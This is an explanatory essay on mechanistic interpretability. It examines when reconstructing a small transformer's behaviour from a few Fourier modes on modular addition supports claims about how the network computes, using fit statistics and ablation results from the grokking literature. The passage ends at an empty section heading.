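# When reconstruction from a few components supports a claim about how a neural network works

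## The modular addition example and what a reconstruction is meant to show

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network turns its inputs into its outputs. Developers design the training process, but training sets the network's weights (the numbers it uses to compute), so researchers have to work out afterwards how the network works. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide this reverse engineering into three steps: break the network into components, describe what each component does, and check the description. Researchers can divide the network's weights, its activations (the intermediate values it computes on a given input) or its outputs into components.

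Researchers often test a claim about how a network works by reconstruction. They keep a few components, discard the rest, and see whether the behaviour comes back. Whether a successful reconstruction shows that the network works by means of those components depends on how much of the rebuilt version the researcher supplied and on what the discarded part contained. The standard example is a small network that does modular addition, which means adding two numbers as on a clock face.

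### Modular addition and grokking

Addition modulo p keeps only the remainder after division by p. With p = 7, the numbers run from 0 to 6, and 5 + 4 gives 2. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small networks on tables of operations like this one. They presented each number as an abstract symbol that revealed neither its digits nor its place in the order. They trained each network on part of a table and tested it on the remaining entries. In one run, on division modulo 97 with half the table for training, the network answered almost perfectly on the training entries within 1,000 steps, but needed close to a million steps to do as well on the entries it had not seen. They called this late success "grokking".

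In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) analyzed a one-layer transformer, a small version of the type of network behind current language models, that was trained to do addition modulo p = 113. They trained it on 30% of the 113² = 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest, so the data covered every possible input.

The network's input is three symbols: a, b and an equals sign. An embedding matrix turns each symbol into a list of 128 values, and four attention heads combine the lists for a and b at the position of the equals sign. A layer of 512 neurons (the MLP, or multilayer perceptron) then computes weighted sums of the result and sets the negative ones to zero (ReLU). A final linear map turns the 512 activations into 113 logits, one score for each possible answer, and the network's answer is the one with the highest logit.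 Softmax converts the logits into probabilities, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability on the right answer. Loss can therefore keep falling after accuracy has reached 100%, as the gap between the right answer's logit and the others grows.

This network also grokked. It memorised its training pairs early and reached near-perfect accuracy on the rest only after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data). Nanda and colleagues found that their networks did not grok without weight decay (a steady pull of all weights towards zero) or some other regularisation. They divide the training run into memorisation up to epoch 1,400, formation of the general method up to 9,400, and a clean-up until 14,000 in which weight decay removes the memorised answers. Test performance barely changes during the middle phase, so they had to detect it by measuring how well the network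 did when restricted to a few waves, which means their account of grokking already depends on a reconstruction. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, tracked other quantities in a two-layer network and divided training differently, into one stage of memorisation and two of generalisation.

Grokking and the waves are not unique to this task. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced grokking on images, language and molecules, and *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) cites reports of similar wave-like features in large language models doing arithmetic. But the small network solves its task with a single circuit (a subset of components and connections that performs one behaviour), and Nanda and colleagues warn that larger models use many more.

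### Fourier modes

The waves come from the discrete Fourier transform. Take any list of p numbers, for instance the weights that connect one neuron to the inputs 0 to p−1. For odd p, one can always write the list as a constant plus a sum of shifted cosine waves:

$$f(x)=\alpha_0+\sum_{k=1}^{(p-1)/2}\alpha_k\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi kx}{p}+\varphi_k\right),\qquad x=0,1,\dots,p-1.$$

The transform computes the heights α and the shifts φ. Each wave is a Fourier mode, and its frequency k is the number of full cycles it makes as x goes from 0 to p. (A shifted cosine is a mixture of an unshifted cosine and a sine.) The formula has one constant and two numbers for each of (p−1)/2 frequencies, for a total of p numbers, as many as there are in the list it describes. It can therefore match any list exactly, including a random one.

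Finding waves in a network is therefore a discovery only if there are few of them. In the words of the lecture *Mechanistic Interpretability*, on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, "a Fourier transform is just a rotation", and there is no reason to expect a randomly initialised matrix to look sparse after one. For p = 113 there are 56 frequencies, but the embedding matrix in Nanda and colleagues' trained network has sizeable components at only six of them. Five of those six (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) also appear in later parts of the network and are its key frequencies. Other training runs of the same design produced three or four key frequencies, with different values of k.

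### The proposed algorithm

Write ω for 2πk/p. For each key frequency k, the explanation has three steps.

1. The embedding turns a into cos(ωa) and sin(ωa), and b into cos(ωb) and sin(ωb). This places each number on a circle.
2. The attention heads and the MLP combine these into waves in the sum: cos(ω(a+b)) = cos(ωa)cos(ωb) − sin(ωa)sin(ωb), and sin(ω(a+b)) = sin(ωa)cos(ωb) + cos(ωa)sin(ωb). On the circle, this is one rotation followed by another.
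3. The last linear map compares the result with each candidate answer c: cos(ω(a+b−c)) = cos(ω(a+b))cos(ωc) + sin(ω(a+b))sin(ωc).

The logit for c adds up the third step over the key frequencies:

$$\text{score}(c)=\sum_k\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}\right).$$

Every wave in this sum reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer.

Step 2 is the hard step for a network because it needs products, and a linear map can only add. An attention head can multiply because it scales the content of each position by the attention on that position. Nanda and colleagues found that two of the four heads each formed products at a single frequency, while the other two mainly amplified the key frequencies. Step 3 is easy because the network already has the waves in a+b and can combine them using cos(ωc) and sin(ωc) as fixed weights.

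*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) generalises the recipe. Each frequency ω assigns a 2 × 2 rotation matrix to every number, and multiplying the matrices for a and b gives the matrix for a+b. Multiplying that by the matrix for −c gives a matrix whose trace is 2cos(ω(a+b−c)). With other matrices, the same scheme covers operations such as combining permutations. The recipe is now standard knowledge in this literature, and *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) summarises it in one sentence as prior work.

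With p = 7, one can do the whole calculation by hand. There are three frequencies, and the score depends only on how far c is from the right answer.

| Distance of c from a+b (mod 7) | Frequency 1 | Frequencies 1 and 2 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (right answer) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 or 6 | 0.62 | 0.40 | −0.5 |
| 2 or 5 | −0.22 | −1.12 | −0.5 |
| 3 or 4 | −0.90 | −0.28 | −0.5 |

One frequency is enough to get every answer right, with a margin of 0.38. Adding a second widens the margin to 1.60, and a third widens it to 3.5. More frequencies make the answers more confident, which lowers the loss.

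The need for several frequencies is greater with p = 113, because a single wave scores some wrong answers almost as high as the correct one. Nanda and colleagues give the example of frequency 14, which scores 0.998 for an answer that is off by 8, compared with 1 for the correct answer. Frequency 35 scores −0.990 for the same wrong answer and cancels the high score. But both frequencies score high for answers that are off by 16 (0.994 and 0.961), so the network needs another frequency, such as 52, whose score is negative there.

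The last column of the table shows that when all frequencies are in equal amounts, the score is one value at the right answer and another value everywhere else. This holds for every odd p. A lookup table that stores all 12,769 answers, with 1 for the right answer and 0 for the wrong ones, therefore has logits that are exactly a constant plus waves in a+b−c at all 56 frequencies. These are the same waves the algorithm uses, even though the lookup table computes nothing. However, its logits would not be concentrated on five frequencies.

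Not every trained network is sparse in that way. In the networks that He and colleagues trained with p = 23 and 512 neurons, each neuron has one frequency, but together the neurons cover all eleven. They prove that, in an idealised version, the neurons' noisy contributions add up to nearly the table's pattern, which is a spike at the right answer, plus two spurious spikes half as high at 2a and 2b. For a network like this, we can learn little about the method from the frequencies in the logits, and the evidence has to come from the neurons.

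### Four claims that a reconstruction may support

Suppose a network for p = 7 has exactly the logits in the last column, and a researcher reproduces its answers from frequency 1 alone. The researcher could draw at least four different conclusions.

The weakest claim is that the component is present. This is true, and the Fourier transform shows it without any reconstruction. But a network may make little use of a component that is present. In the model Nanda and colleagues studied, the embedding contains a sixth frequency that later parts of the network don't use significantly.

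A stronger claim is that the component is sufficient, meaning that the behaviour remains without the others. The reconstruction supports this directly, because removing frequencies 2 and 3 leaves all 49 answers correct.

A sufficient component may not be necessary. To test for necessity, the researcher ablates frequency 1, replacing its value with zero, an average, or its value on another input, and keeps the rest. Frequencies 2 and 3 again give the right answer a score of 2 and wrong answers at most 0.40, so the network still gets all 49 answers right. Whether a component is necessary depends on which behaviour must be preserved. For accuracy, each of the three frequencies is sufficient and none is necessary. But removing any one of them raises the loss from 0.17 to 0.53, so a researcher who cares about loss would call all three necessary.

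Nanda and colleagues ran both tests on the network with p = 113, and the key frequencies passed both when measured by loss. *Grokking Can Be Steered* adds a useful control with p = 31. It keeps or removes the strongest input frequencies, then does the same with randomly chosen frequencies. This separates the effect of those particular frequencies from the effect of removing the same number of any frequencies.

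People usually want to support a fourth claim, that the intact network uses the components in the way described. Tests on the logits alone cannot show whether this is true, because two networks can produce identical logits through entirely different computations. Each step of the description needs its own evidence. For step 2, Nanda and colleagues checked whether the MLP activations contain waves in a+b that the last map can use, and found close approximations to them.

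A description can also identify the right frequencies but misdescribe the step. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, trained networks with one hidden layer and no attention on addition modulo 97. The input weights of most neurons have a single dominant frequency, as the standard account predicts, but they jump between a high and a low value like a square wave. "The network represents its inputs as sines and cosines" would be a poor description of these weights, even though a Fourier transform picks out a clear frequency and phase for each neuron. Nanda, in a later review of his first write-up, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, says that even the transformer had some details "we didn't fully understand".

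### How much the analyst supplies

"Reconstruction" covers procedures that differ in how much comes from the network and how much from the person studying it.

A projection keeps the network's own values for the components the analyst chooses and sets the rest to zero. Nanda and colleagues do this when they transform the logits, delete every frequency outside the key five, and transform back. The discarded part, called the residual, can also be worth studying. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) examines networks trained on data with many wrong labels and splits their weights into a part at each neuron's dominant frequency and a residual. The first part does well on test questions on its own. The residual contributes little to test performance, but it is not noise, because it largely keeps the network's ability to reproduce the wrong labels it memorised.

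In a fitted approximation, the analyst also chooses the form. Nanda and colleagues assume that the logits are a weighted sum of the five waves cos(ω(a+b−c)) and choose the five weights by least squares. These weights are the only numbers taken from the data, which contain 113³, or about 1.44 million, logits. The form gives every pair (a, b) the same scores, shifted to match that pair's answer, so it cannot capture differences in the network's confidence between pairs. It also cannot reproduce the mistakes of a network that gets some pairs right and others wrong.

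An idealised rebuild goes further and replaces some of the network's values with values from a formula. Swaroop takes one frequency and three phases from each of his 256 neurons, so four numbers replace each neuron's 291 weights. He makes the waves either cosines or square waves, sets all their heights to 1, and sets the biases (the constants neurons add to their sums) to zero.

The example furthest from a trained network is a proof in *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) that weights set to cosine waves, with random phases for the inputs and the sum of those phases for the output, solve modular addition with a probability that approaches 1 as the hidden layer grows. The proof shows what such weights can do, but it uses no measurements of a trained network, so it cannot show that any trained network works this way.

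### Matching the network and doing the task

One can score a reconstruction against the network or against the correct answers. The usual score against the network is variance explained. If y stands for the network's logits, ȳ for their mean and ŷ for the reconstructed logits, then

$$\text{variance explained}=1-\frac{\sum (y-\hat y)^2}{\sum (y-\bar y)^2}.$$

The top of the fraction is the squared size of the residual. The score against the correct answers is accuracy or loss.

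A reconstruction can have high accuracy but explain little of the variance, or the reverse. In the p = 7 network with all three frequencies, each wave carries an equal share of the variance, so a reconstruction from frequency 1 alone explains a third of it and still answers every question correctly. The reverse can happen if we add a large amount to all the logits for each input pair, where the amount depends on the pair but is the same for every candidate answer. Softmax cancels this amount, so neither the answers nor the probabilities change. But the added term may make up nearly all the variance, in which case a reconstruction that captured only this term would explain close to 100% of the variance and answer at chance.

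A reconstruction is faithful to the extent that it matches the network, including the network's errors, so one that does the task better than the network has left something out. Chughtai and colleagues used two patterns to approximate the logits of a network that combines permutations. The loss fell by 70%, which they took as confirmation of their algorithm. The drop does suggest that the two patterns carry the useful part of the logits. But it also shows that the rest of the logit variation was making the network's predictions worse, which a full account of the network would have to explain.

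The gap is widest in Swaroop's rebuild. For networks trained with 30% of their labels corrupted, the rebuilt versions answer 95.8% of the held-out questions correctly, while the original networks answer only 0.40% correctly. The two therefore give different answers to at least 95% of the questions. Swaroop concludes that the weights already encode the frequencies and phases of a correct algorithm. The result supports this claim about what the weights contain, but it doesn't explain how the networks arrive at their own answers, which are nearly all wrong.

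## How closely a few Fourier modes fit the network

Nanda and colleagues begin their case for the algorithm by approximating each part of the transformer with a few waves and measuring how much the approximation misses.

| Part of the network | Approximation | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Six frequencies | The other 50 have negligible size |
| Attention patterns of the four heads | One frequency per head | 97.9–99.1% of variance |
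| Neurons | One frequency per neuron | Over 85% of variance for 433 of 512 neurons |
| Ten weighted sums of neurons that the last map uses | One wave in a+b for each sum | 93.2–98.2% of variance |
| Map from neurons to logits | Five frequencies | Residual under 0.55% of the map's norm |
| Logits | Five waves in a+b−c | 95% of variance |

### What each fit leaves out

The fit to the embedding includes the sixth frequency, which later parts of the network do not use significantly, so a close fit to one set of weights cannot show which frequencies matter.

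The approximation for each neuron is a quadratic polynomial in the waves of one frequency, with a constant, the waves in a and in b, and their products. The algorithm needs only the combinations of products that form waves in a+b, so a neuron can fit well even when much of its activity comes from other terms. The 85% cutoff also admits neurons with nearly 15% of their variance unexplained, and 79 neurons fall below it. Those 79 might mix several frequencies or follow none, which the statistic doesn't distinguish. Swaroop's networks have a similar minority of about 23 neurons out of 256 with no dominant frequency. Silencing them changes accuracy by only 0.0004 on average, although accuracy is a coarse measure of what a neuron does.

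The figure for the final map looks far better than the others partly because it compares norms (square roots of the sum of squared entries), while variance explained compares squares. Squaring 0.55% gives 0.003%, so five frequencies account for more than 99.99% of the map by the squared measure. Conversely, if 95% of the logits' variance is explained, the residual is still about 22% as large as the logits by norm. The map also omits a direct path that carries information around the MLP. When Nanda and colleagues set this path to zero, accuracy did not change, but the loss rose from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 9.1 × 10⁻⁷.

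Since the map outputs almost nothing outside the five frequencies, most of the missing 5% in the logits has to come from earlier in the network. For each key frequency, the map takes two weighted sums of the 512 neurons, and multiplies one by cos(ωc) and the other by sin(ωc). The algorithm predicts that all ten sums are waves in a+b. For frequency 52, the main terms of the sum that goes with the cosine are

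$$60.5\cos(\omega a)\cos(\omega b)-65.5\sin(\omega a)\sin(\omega b).$$

An exact wave in a+b would have equal coefficients. The mismatch between the coefficients here accounts for only about 0.16% of the variance, but the single wave leaves 2.6% unexplained, so most of the error lies in smaller terms. The average error over the ten sums, with larger sums given more weight, is about 3.5%, which is most of the missing 5%. The residual in the logits therefore consists largely of waves in c at the right frequencies, whose heights and positions vary between input pairs in ways the formula does not describe.

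A residual of this size need not change any answers. Suppose all five waves had a height of 1. The right answer would score 5, and the highest-scoring wrong answer, which is off by 16, would score 2.59. The unexplained 5% would have a typical size of 0.36 per logit, much less than the gap of 2.41. If the residual stays small everywhere, the network can get every answer right whatever the residual contains.

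The fit is not always so good. Nanda and colleagues repeated the analysis on 27 other networks that varied in size, training data, modulus and regularisation. In one, trained on 80% of the pairs, the formula explains only 63.9% of the logit variance, although the test loss is just 5.8 × 10⁻⁷. The analysis finds two key frequencies in this network, 38 and 41. If we scale the sum of their waves to a variance of 1, the right answer exceeds the best wrong answer by at most 0.17, whatever weights we give the two waves. On the same scale, the residual has a typical size of 0.75. If the residual were random noise, the network would make many mistakes, but its test accuracy is above 99.95%.

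So this residual must have some structure. It might add the same amount to every candidate answer for a given pair, or make the waves taller for some pairs than for others. Neither would change an answer. It might also contain part of the method that the analysis missed. The 63.9% figure is compatible with all three possibilities.

### Why a small number of modes counts as evidence

Because all 56 frequencies together can match any list, we need to know how well a few of them would match random weights. In a list of 113 independent random numbers, the five strongest frequencies hold about 30% of the power (the total squared size of the waves). In a random matrix with 512 such columns, the five strongest hold only about 10%, because the same five must be used for every column. In the trained map, the five strongest hold over 99.99%, which chance cannot explain.

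Nanda and colleagues also trained networks with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. Two of these networks learned the task, with test losses below 10⁻⁸, even though their embeddings were not sparse in Fourier modes. The formula still explained 86% of the logit variance in one network, using seven key frequencies, and 89% in the other, using six. Nanda and colleagues suggest that dropout forces a network to store its method redundantly, and that these networks may also have needed longer training.

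A deeper objection is that the analyst chose the basis, the set of patterns used to decompose the weights. Any list of numbers can be made to look simple by choosing a basis that includes the list itself, because it then needs only one component. The lookup table, which needs all 56 frequencies in the Fourier basis, is sparse in the ordinary basis, with one non-zero logit per input pair. A single wave is sparse in the Fourier basis but not in the ordinary one. Sparsity is therefore good evidence only if there is a reason to use the basis other than that it makes these particular weights look sparse.

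*Probability-Signature Dynamics* gives such a reason by deriving the waves from the training data. When a has a fixed value x, the right answer is b shifted by x places, so a matrix that shifts every list by x places records which answer goes with each b. Shifting by x and then by y gives the same result as shifting by y and then by x, so the shift matrices commute. They therefore share a set of eigenvectors, which are patterns that a matrix only multiplies by a constant. If a shift of one place multiplies a pattern by ω, each entry is ω times its neighbour. After p shifts the pattern is back where it started, so ω^p = 1. The patterns that satisfy this are the Fourier modes, written with complex numbers.

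The same paper shows that, if the initial weights are small, the leading terms of the training equations act on each frequency separately. One frequency in a neuron can then outgrow the others, and weight decay eliminates neurons in which no frequency grows fast enough. This derivation identifies the Fourier basis without using trained weights, but it describes early training in a simple network with a smooth activation function, so it does not establish how the trained transformer works.

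### Waves that come from the analysis

The objection has more force when the analyst computes the basis from the data. Principal component analysis (PCA) does this by finding the patterns that explain the most variance in the measurements. Cavalli-Sforza and colleagues applied it to genetic variation across Europe and interpreted the resulting gradients as traces of ancient population expansions. The review *Simulation of Molecular Data under Diverse Evolutionary Scenarios* recounts that Novembre and Stephens then showed that similar gradients can arise under isolation by distance, where populations are genetically similar simply because they are close together. *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation* (Frichot, Schoville and colleagues, 2012) likewise describes periodic shapes in maps of principal components that come from local correlation and obscure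 signs of real migrations.

Suppose the places lie on a ring and the correlation between any two depends only on the distance between them. Shifting every place around the ring by the same amount then leaves the correlations unchanged, so the principal components are Fourier modes, whatever process produced the data. If nearby places resemble each other, the lowest-frequency modes account for the most variance. The result holds approximately for places on a line or a map.

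This artefact does not explain the transformer's key frequencies. The Fourier transform uses a fixed set of waves and can return a result spread across many frequencies, as it does for random weights. The network also receives its numbers as unrelated symbols, so at the start of training 5 is no more similar to 6 than to 90. Smoothness would favour frequencies 1, 2 and 3 over 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and the same ones in every run, but the key frequencies change with the random seed. PCA on inputs with a natural order, such as dates or positions, would be much more prone to it.

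### Operations that do not look sparse

*Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues, 2024) reports the same kind of Fourier analysis on one-layer transformers that learned other operations modulo 97. It measures sparsity by the share of sine and cosine waves that are at least half as strong as the strongest wave of the same type. This share falls as the network learns addition but stays at 100% for multiplication. The multiplication network still generalises, although its embedding uses every frequency about equally and favours cosines over sines.

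Multiplication may still have a few-mode solution in a different basis. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3.

| Exponent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 3 (mod 7) | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Modulo 7, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Apart from the number 0, multiplication modulo 7 is therefore addition modulo 6 with different labels, and a network could solve it by rotating exponents around a circle. A wave that alternates between +1 and −1 as the exponent increases is +1 at the numbers 1, 2 and 4 and −1 at 3, 5 and 6. An ordinary Fourier transform over the numbers finds all three frequencies in this wave, with exactly equal strength. For larger primes too, the sine and cosine of one frequency in the exponents together have equal strength at every ordinary frequency, which is the pattern Furuta and colleagues observed.

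This is only a conjecture, since they do not attempt a full account of how their network multiplies, but one of their experiments fits it. They froze the middle layers of a transformer that had learned addition and trained a new embedding and output layer for multiplication. With limited training data, this network learned faster than one trained from scratch. Freezing the embedding from addition instead made learning harder. We would expect these results if the two networks used the same method but labelled the numbers differently.

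The results for other operations are harder to interpret. For subtraction, which should need only a change of sign, the embedding is sparse, but the map to the logits favours cosines, and removing frequencies outside the key set has subtle effects. For a² + ab + b², the embedding never becomes sparse. Furuta and colleagues call this polynomial non-factorizable and write that the network fails to generalise, although their results also list it as succeeding when 80% of the pairs are used for training. Their default was 30%, so the non-sparse embedding may come from a network that had not learned the operation. The polynomial does factor modulo 97, as (a − 35b)(a − 61b), so a network could in principle use a method that combines addition with multiplication.

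### The right frequency with the wrong shape

Even in the right basis, one mode can fit a set of weights well and misdescribe them. A square wave that alternates between +1 and −1 has the expansion

$$\operatorname{sign}(\cos x)=\frac{4}{\pi}\left(\cos x-\frac{\cos 3x}{3}+\frac{\cos 5x}{5}-\cdots\right).$$

A cosine of height A has an average squared value of A²/2, and the square wave has an average squared value of 1. The leading mode has height 4/π, so it contains (4/π)²/2 = 8/π², or about 81%, of the power. The third harmonic (the mode with three times the leading frequency) contains 9% and the fifth 3.2%. A one-mode fit explains 81% of the variance and has exactly the right frequency and phase, but it replaces two flat levels and a jump with a smooth curve that reaches 1.27.

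The weights Swaroop measured in ReLU networks lie between these two shapes. In wide networks, the third harmonic is on average 0.22 times as high as the leading mode and the fifth 0.07 times, compared with 0.33 and 0.20 in an ideal square wave. The other harmonics are at 0.04 to 0.06, so the third is clearly larger than they are and the fifth only slightly larger. If the third and fifth were the only additional modes, the leading mode would hold about 95% of the power, and a one-mode fit would look excellent.

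Swaroop also tested the shape directly by measuring the share of weights that lie within 10% of a neuron's typical high or low value. An ideal square wave would score 100%, and a pure cosine about 30%. The ReLU networks average 68%, while networks with three smoother activation functions (GELU, SiLU and tanh) average between 38% and 43%. In another test, Swaroop compared each neuron's weights with an ideal square wave and with a cosine, and reports that the square wave fits better in all 15 runs. The statistics support a weaker claim, that neurons with a clear frequency lean further towards the square wave than neurons without one. They do not establish that the square wave fits better than the cosine.

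The shape can be easy to miss in a plot of frequencies because harmonics wrap around. With p = 97, a square wave of frequency 20 has its third harmonic at 60, which is the same as frequency 37, and its fifth at 100, which is the same as frequency 3. An analyst would see one strong frequency and two weak ones that appear unrelated to it.

A neuron behaves differently depending on whether its input weights are square waves or cosines. With ideal square waves of height 1 and no bias, each input contributes +1 or −1, so after ReLU the neuron outputs 2 if both contribute +1 and 0 otherwise. Its output therefore depends only on whether both inputs fall in particular halves of the cycle. With cosine weights, it also depends on where in those halves they fall. Accuracy doesn't show which description is right, because when Swaroop rebuilt cleanly trained networks with either shape of input weight,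 they answered over 99.9% of the test questions correctly.

### How much of the activity should fit

One might expect a correct account of the features to explain nearly all of their activity, but the algorithm itself can leave most of it unexplained. Consider a neuron that adds a wave in a to a wave in b and squares the result. With A = ωa and B = ωb,

$$(\cos A+\cos B)^2=1+\tfrac12\cos 2A+\tfrac12\cos 2B+\cos(A+B)+\cos(A-B).$$

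Only the term in A+B helps with addition, and it holds two fifths of the variance. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) point out in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* that this share is still only two fifths in the squaring-neuron network that separates right from wrong answers by the widest possible margin. The other three fifths are by-products of squaring, which the output weights can cancel across neurons.

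They use this share, which they call the Fourier fraction, to follow training in ReLU networks with one hidden layer and p = 31. In 20 runs, they examined a window of 7,500 updates chosen in advance. Throughout the window, each network answered every training question correctly and its training loss varied by less than 8%, while the Fourier fraction rose from about 0.02 to 0.12 and accuracy on unseen pairs rose from zero to over 90%. Random activity would have a Fourier fraction of about 0.03, so the final value is about four times chance but still well below two fifths.

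The training method contributed to this result. Its updates have the same length however small the gradient is, so the weights can keep moving while the loss stays flat. Ordinary training may behave differently. The runs still show that features can keep changing while the training loss is steady, so a fit made at one point in training may not hold later.

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan also fitted a separate linear output layer to the hidden activations, using only the training pairs. This layer reached 90% accuracy on unseen pairs more than 3,000 updates before the network's own output did. During that interval, the hidden layer already contained what was needed to add unseen pairs, but the network still got many of them wrong.

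## Removing and keeping Fourier modes

A fit statistic measures how much of the network's activity the waves miss, but not whether the missing part affects the answers. To find out, Nanda and colleagues altered the trained transformer at several points and measured its test loss again. The intact network has a test loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, while guessing uniformly among the 113 answers would give ln 113, or 4.73.

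| Where | What the altered network uses | Test loss |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | A straight line instead of the curve that sets the attention | 2.12 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Neurons | One-frequency polynomials instead of 433 neurons | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Neurons | Only waves in a+b at the key frequencies | 5.54 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Neurons | Only the ten weighted sums that the last map reads | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Neurons | Everything except those ten sums | 5.27 |
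| Logits | Only the key frequencies | 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Logits | Five fitted waves in a+b−c | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |

### What each change replaces

Each attention head divides its attention almost entirely between a and b. The share that goes to a is a sigmoid (an S-shaped function) of the difference between the scores for a and b. If this function were a straight line, the head would multiply waves exactly, as the algorithm requires. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the sigmoid with its best-fitting line and let the later steps run as usual, the loss fell by 12%. They also set whole parts of the network to zero. The loss was 24.3 without the attention heads and 19.1 without the direct path around them. The network needs both parts, but these two results give little information about what either one computes.

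Replacing the activations of the 433 well-fitted MLP neurons with polynomials in the waves of one frequency, while leaving the other 79 neurons alone, raised the loss by 3% and did not change accuracy. A stricter version, which kept only the parts of each neuron's activation that are waves in a+b at the key frequencies, lowered the loss by 77%.

They also tested the ten weighted sums of neurons that the last map uses to build the logits. Keeping only these sums halved the loss, and removing them raised it to 5.27. The test allows the sums to depend on a and b in any way, so it does not check whether they are waves in a+b.

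They applied a Fourier transform to the logits over all pairs (a, b), deleted some of the waves, and transformed back. Deleting any one key frequency raised the loss substantially, while deleting any of the other 51 did not raise it. Deleting everything except the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70%. This filter keeps 40 of the 12,769 components, or eight per key frequency. Eight is the total number of waves in a alone (two), b alone (two) and their products (four), so the filter appears to keep more than the waves in a+b.

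Four other training runs of the same design gave similar results. Removing all the key frequencies from the logits raised the loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁷ to between 6.5 and 11, and removing all the other frequencies lowered it to about 6 × 10⁻⁸.

### How large the improvements are

The 70% fall in loss hardly changes the network's probabilities because the starting loss is so small. The typical probability on the right answer rises from 0.99999976 to 0.99999993.

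We can also express the change in logits. If all 112 wrong answers have the same logit, and the right answer exceeds them by a gap g, then for large g

$$\text{loss}\approx 112\,e^{-g}.$$

A loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ corresponds to a gap of 20.0 logits, and a loss of 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ to a gap of 21.2, so the filter has the same effect as widening the gap by 6%. By the same conversion, the 77% improvement is equivalent to widening the gap by 1.5 logits, halving the loss to widening it by 0.7, and the 3% increase in loss from the polynomials to narrowing it by 0.03.

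This conversion also shows that Nanda and colleagues judge two changes of similar size by different standards. Setting the direct path around the MLP to zero raises the loss by the equivalent of 1.3 logits, which they treat as small enough to ignore because the baseline is so low. The 77% improvement is about the same size in logits, but they take it as validation of the algorithm. Both changes are small compared with the effect of removing the key frequencies, which eliminates the whole gap.

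An average loss this low can also depend on very few pairs. The losses on the test set's roughly 8,900 pairs add up to only 0.002, which is the loss on a single pair if the network gives the right answer a probability of 0.998. A large relative change in the average loss could therefore come from a few difficult pairs, while the network's behaviour on the others stayed the same.

### Why removing something can help

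A faithful reconstruction would leave the loss unchanged, so a reduced network that does better than the original is less faithful to it. By that standard, the polynomial substitution, which slightly increased the loss, is closer to the network than the stricter version, which reduced the loss by 77%. Even an unchanged average loss would not guarantee a match, because the outputs for individual pairs could change in ways that cancel out in the average.

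Deleting a part can lower the loss even if nothing in that part works against the right answer. Suppose the gap is 22 for half of the pairs and 18 for the other half. The average loss is then 3.8 times what it would be with a gap of 20 everywhere, because lowering the gap to 18 adds far more loss than raising it to 22 removes. Removing this variation would lower the loss by 73% without changing the average gap. Unsystematic differences between pairs are therefore enough to explain improvements as large as those Nanda and colleagues found.

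Furuta and colleagues looked for the source of the improvement in their own addition network, with p = 97. They split the logits into a part at the key frequencies, a part at the other frequencies, and the remainder.

| Parts of the logits kept | Loss for addition | Loss for subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 1.01 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.34 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Key frequencies | 4.99 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.714 |
| Key and other frequencies | 4.99 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.558 |
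| Key frequencies and residual | 1.02 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.35 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Other frequencies | 4.576 | 7.74 |
| Residual | 5.385 | 21.8 |

For addition, the whole improvement comes from dropping the residual. Dropping the other frequencies makes almost no difference, and on their own they give the loss of a uniform guess, which is 4.575 for 97 answers. The residual on its own is worse than a uniform guess because it gives the answers unequal scores that don't favour the right one. A similar residual could also explain why removing the key frequencies from Nanda and colleagues' networks gives losses above 4.73.

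If the residual contained memorised answers, it would help on training pairs and hurt performance on the others. Furuta and colleagues compare their restricted losses with the training loss, so if they computed both on the same pairs, the residual was unhelpful even on the training pairs.

The subtraction network fails this test. Keeping only its key frequencies multiplies the loss by about five million, and restoring the other frequencies hardly helps. Restoring the residual instead recovers most of the performance. The key frequencies are therefore not sufficient for subtraction, even though the network's embedding is as sparse as the one for addition.

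### Filtering the output and changing the inside

Deleting a wave from the final logits changes the output after the network has finished computing. A lookup table that stored the transformer's logits would give the same result under any filter on the logits. The logit tests therefore show which waves in the output support good answers, but not how the network computed the logits.

The filter also works on the outputs for all 12,769 pairs at once, which no step in the network can do, so the filtered logits for one pair depend on the network's logits for other pairs. Keeping only waves in a+b replaces each pair's logits with an average over the 113 pairs that have the same sum, then smooths the averages. This largely cancels errors that differ from pair to pair, so some of the improvement may come from the averaging.

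Changes to the neurons reach further inside the network, because the altered activations still have to pass through its output weights. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the waves in a+b, the right answers could come out only if the output weights combined those waves correctly. A lookup table has no such step to test. But the researchers computed the wave parts from each neuron's activations on all pairs, so the averaging problem remains. An intervention tests the steps that come after it, so overwriting the activations does not test how attention and the MLP produced them.

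The figure of 5.27 from the test on the ten weighted sums adds little to what the fit to the last map had already shown. The sums account for nearly all of that map, so removing them cuts the MLP off from the output almost completely. If the network needs its MLP, the loss would then rise to around chance or worse whatever the sums contained.

Replacing the curve in the attention heads with a straight line tests more of the computation, because the MLP then has to compute new activations from the altered input and the last map has to turn them into logits. The low loss supports the claim that the curve is not essential to the method, but it doesn't show how the MLP turns products of waves into clean waves in a+b.

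### Restricted and excluded loss

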